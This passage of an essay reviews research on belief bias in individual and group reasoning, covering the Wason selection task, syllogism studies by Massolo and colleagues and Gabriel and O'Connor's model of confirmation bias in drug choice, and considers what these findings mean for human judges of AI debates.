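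Participants in the syllogism experiments favoured believable conclusions even though they were judging other people's arguments, which is when people should be most careful. A judge of AI systems also always reads someone else's arguments, so she may show the same bias. When she works alone, nobody has examined her reason for her verdict. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) explores AI systems that analyse people's reasons for a decision and encourage them to reconsider. This help is a problem for a judge of AI systems because it would come from the same kind of system she is meant to be checking.

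### Groups solving logic problems

The best evidence that discussion helps comes from the Wason selection task. In one version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could.

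*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) reviews earlier experiments with this task. In a 1998 study by Moshman and Geil, about 9% of people working alone succeeded, compared with 70% of groups. Two later comparisons found success rates of 9% for individuals and 50% for groups, and 20% for individuals and 63% for groups.

Groups could do better than individuals just by adopting the right answer whenever one member had it. If each person has a 9% chance of solving the problem, a group of six will include at least one solver about 43% of the time. The 1998 groups' 70% success rate is well above that, so some of them probably worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start.

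Massolo and colleagues then tested belief bias in groups, apparently for the first time. In their first study, 119 Argentinian students judged eight syllogisms alone, and 120 others discussed the same syllogisms in groups of three to five until they agreed. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how often individuals and groups accepted each type of argument.

| Type of argument | Individuals | Groups |
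|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 84% | 95% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 53% | 69% |
| Invalid, believable | 39% | 51% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 12% | 9% |

Groups answered an average of 6.07 out of 8 syllogisms correctly, compared with 5.70 for individuals. Their advantage came entirely from valid arguments, on which groups were 81% accurate and individuals 68%. On invalid arguments, groups were 70% accurate and individuals 74%, and groups did reliably worse on those with believable conclusions.

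Massolo and colleagues conclude that discussion slightly reduces belief bias, but their belief index didn't differ reliably between discussion groups and individuals. Under the simple signal detection model, the gap between the criteria for believable and unbelievable conclusions was about 0.9 for individuals and 1.2 for groups, so belief shifted the criterion at least as much for groups as for individuals.

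Groups may have been better at distinguishing valid from invalid arguments (discriminability, or d′). For unbelievable conclusions, d′ rises from about 1.2 to 1.8, because groups accepted more of the valid arguments and slightly fewer of the invalid ones. For believable conclusions, it rises from about 1.3 to 1.6, but this rise depends on the model used to calculate d′, since groups accepted about 11 percentage points more of both the valid and the invalid arguments. Groups seem to have reasoned somewhat better but also accepted arguments more readily, and this greater readiness had the larger effect on invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

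All these differences are less certain than the published tests suggest. The analysis treated the 120 group members as separate cases, although each group gave only one answer to each syllogism. There were at most 40 groups, and the overall difference barely reached statistical significance (p = .04) even when every member was counted separately.

The groups accepted invalid, believable arguments 51% of the time. If three people who each had a 39% chance of accepting such an argument had voted independently, the majority would have accepted it about 34% of the time. Voting therefore doesn't explain the groups' poor result, so something in the discussion pushed them towards acceptance.

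One of these arguments had the premises that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion that some writers are not famous women. Massolo and colleagues explain the result with selective processing theory, in which people who believe a conclusion look for a situation that supports it. That is easy here, because anyone can think of a male writer, and a group is more likely to find such a situation when more of its members look for one. To reject the argument, somebody has to imagine a world in which every writer is a famous woman who doesn't act, and people in a group where everyone believes the conclusion have little reason to try.

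In the second study, 115 students solved the syllogisms alone, then in groups, then alone again. They averaged about 5.4 correct answers at first, 6.25 in groups and 5.8 afterwards. (The paper gives the first average as .41, which must be a misprint because its logic index implies 5.42.) Groups again did no better on invalid arguments. Afterwards, individuals were reliably better only on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since the students saw the same syllogisms three times and no comparison group solved them three times without a discussion.

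The gains are small compared with those on the selection task, partly because individuals already got 71% of the syllogisms right, which left less room for improvement. The tasks also differ in people's prior beliefs, which matters for judges. Most people have no opinion about what is behind a card, so most will readily accept a good explanation, but a group of students will share most of their beliefs about writers and lions. When a mistake comes from a belief everyone holds, adding people doesn't add anyone who will challenge it. The people who discussed Carro and colleagues' technology debates had mixed beliefs, and they became more confident without becoming more accurate.

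### When biased people share evidence

Stubborn disagreement can sometimes help a group. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2022) studies this with a computer model. It builds on a 1998 model by Bala and Goyal, in which a group learns which of several slot machines to play (*Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning*, 2026).

Doctors who choose between two drugs face a similar problem. In each round, every doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, counts how many patients recover and shares the result with the colleagues she is in contact with. The doctors then revise their beliefs. Unbiased doctors take all results into account, while biased doctors may ignore a result that seems unlikely given what they already believe.

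The model assumes that one drug really is better, that doctors report their results honestly, and that they share results rather than arguments. It also assumes that the group learns about a drug only while somebody is prescribing it, which is why bias can help.

Gabriel and O'Connor found that moderate bias often improved group learning because it kept the group considering a wider variety of options. For example, if an old drug cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, a doctor who gives the new drug to ten patients will still see four or fewer recover about one time in six. If early results are bad, unbiased doctors may all decide that the old drug is better and stop prescribing the new one. They then get no more evidence about the new drug and never discover their mistake. A doctor who is attached to the new drug ignores the bad result and keeps prescribing it, and her later results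 can persuade the others to return to it.

Too much bias has the opposite effect. Doctors who prefer the old drug then ignore the new one's good results, however many they see, and the group stays divided. *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* describes this as long-term polarization and failed learning. In the abstract of a talk at LSE, the philosopher Kevin Zollman reports a related model in which biased scientists do better than unbiased ones, but small changes in who communicates with whom can turn an excellent community into an abysmal one. This makes it hard to recommend any particular amount of bias to a real group.

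When a panel of judges reads a finished debate, their opinions don't affect what evidence they get, as the doctors' opinions do. Their bias therefore does the same harm as in the model, by making them disregard good evidence, without the benefit of keeping a neglected option under test. Judges who can question the debaters are more like the doctors. A judge who refuses to accept the favoured answer may keep asking about it after the others have lost interest, and her questions could expose a mistake that the panel would otherwise have missed.

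Cardiff University's *How should we live our intellectual lives* argues that when highly biased people on opposite sides deliberate, they often end up further apart, and that open-minded judges or moderators can often prevent this. AI debate divides the roles similarly, with debaters arguing opposite sides and a judge deciding between them, as long as the judge doesn't already favor one side or share the debaters' stubbornness.
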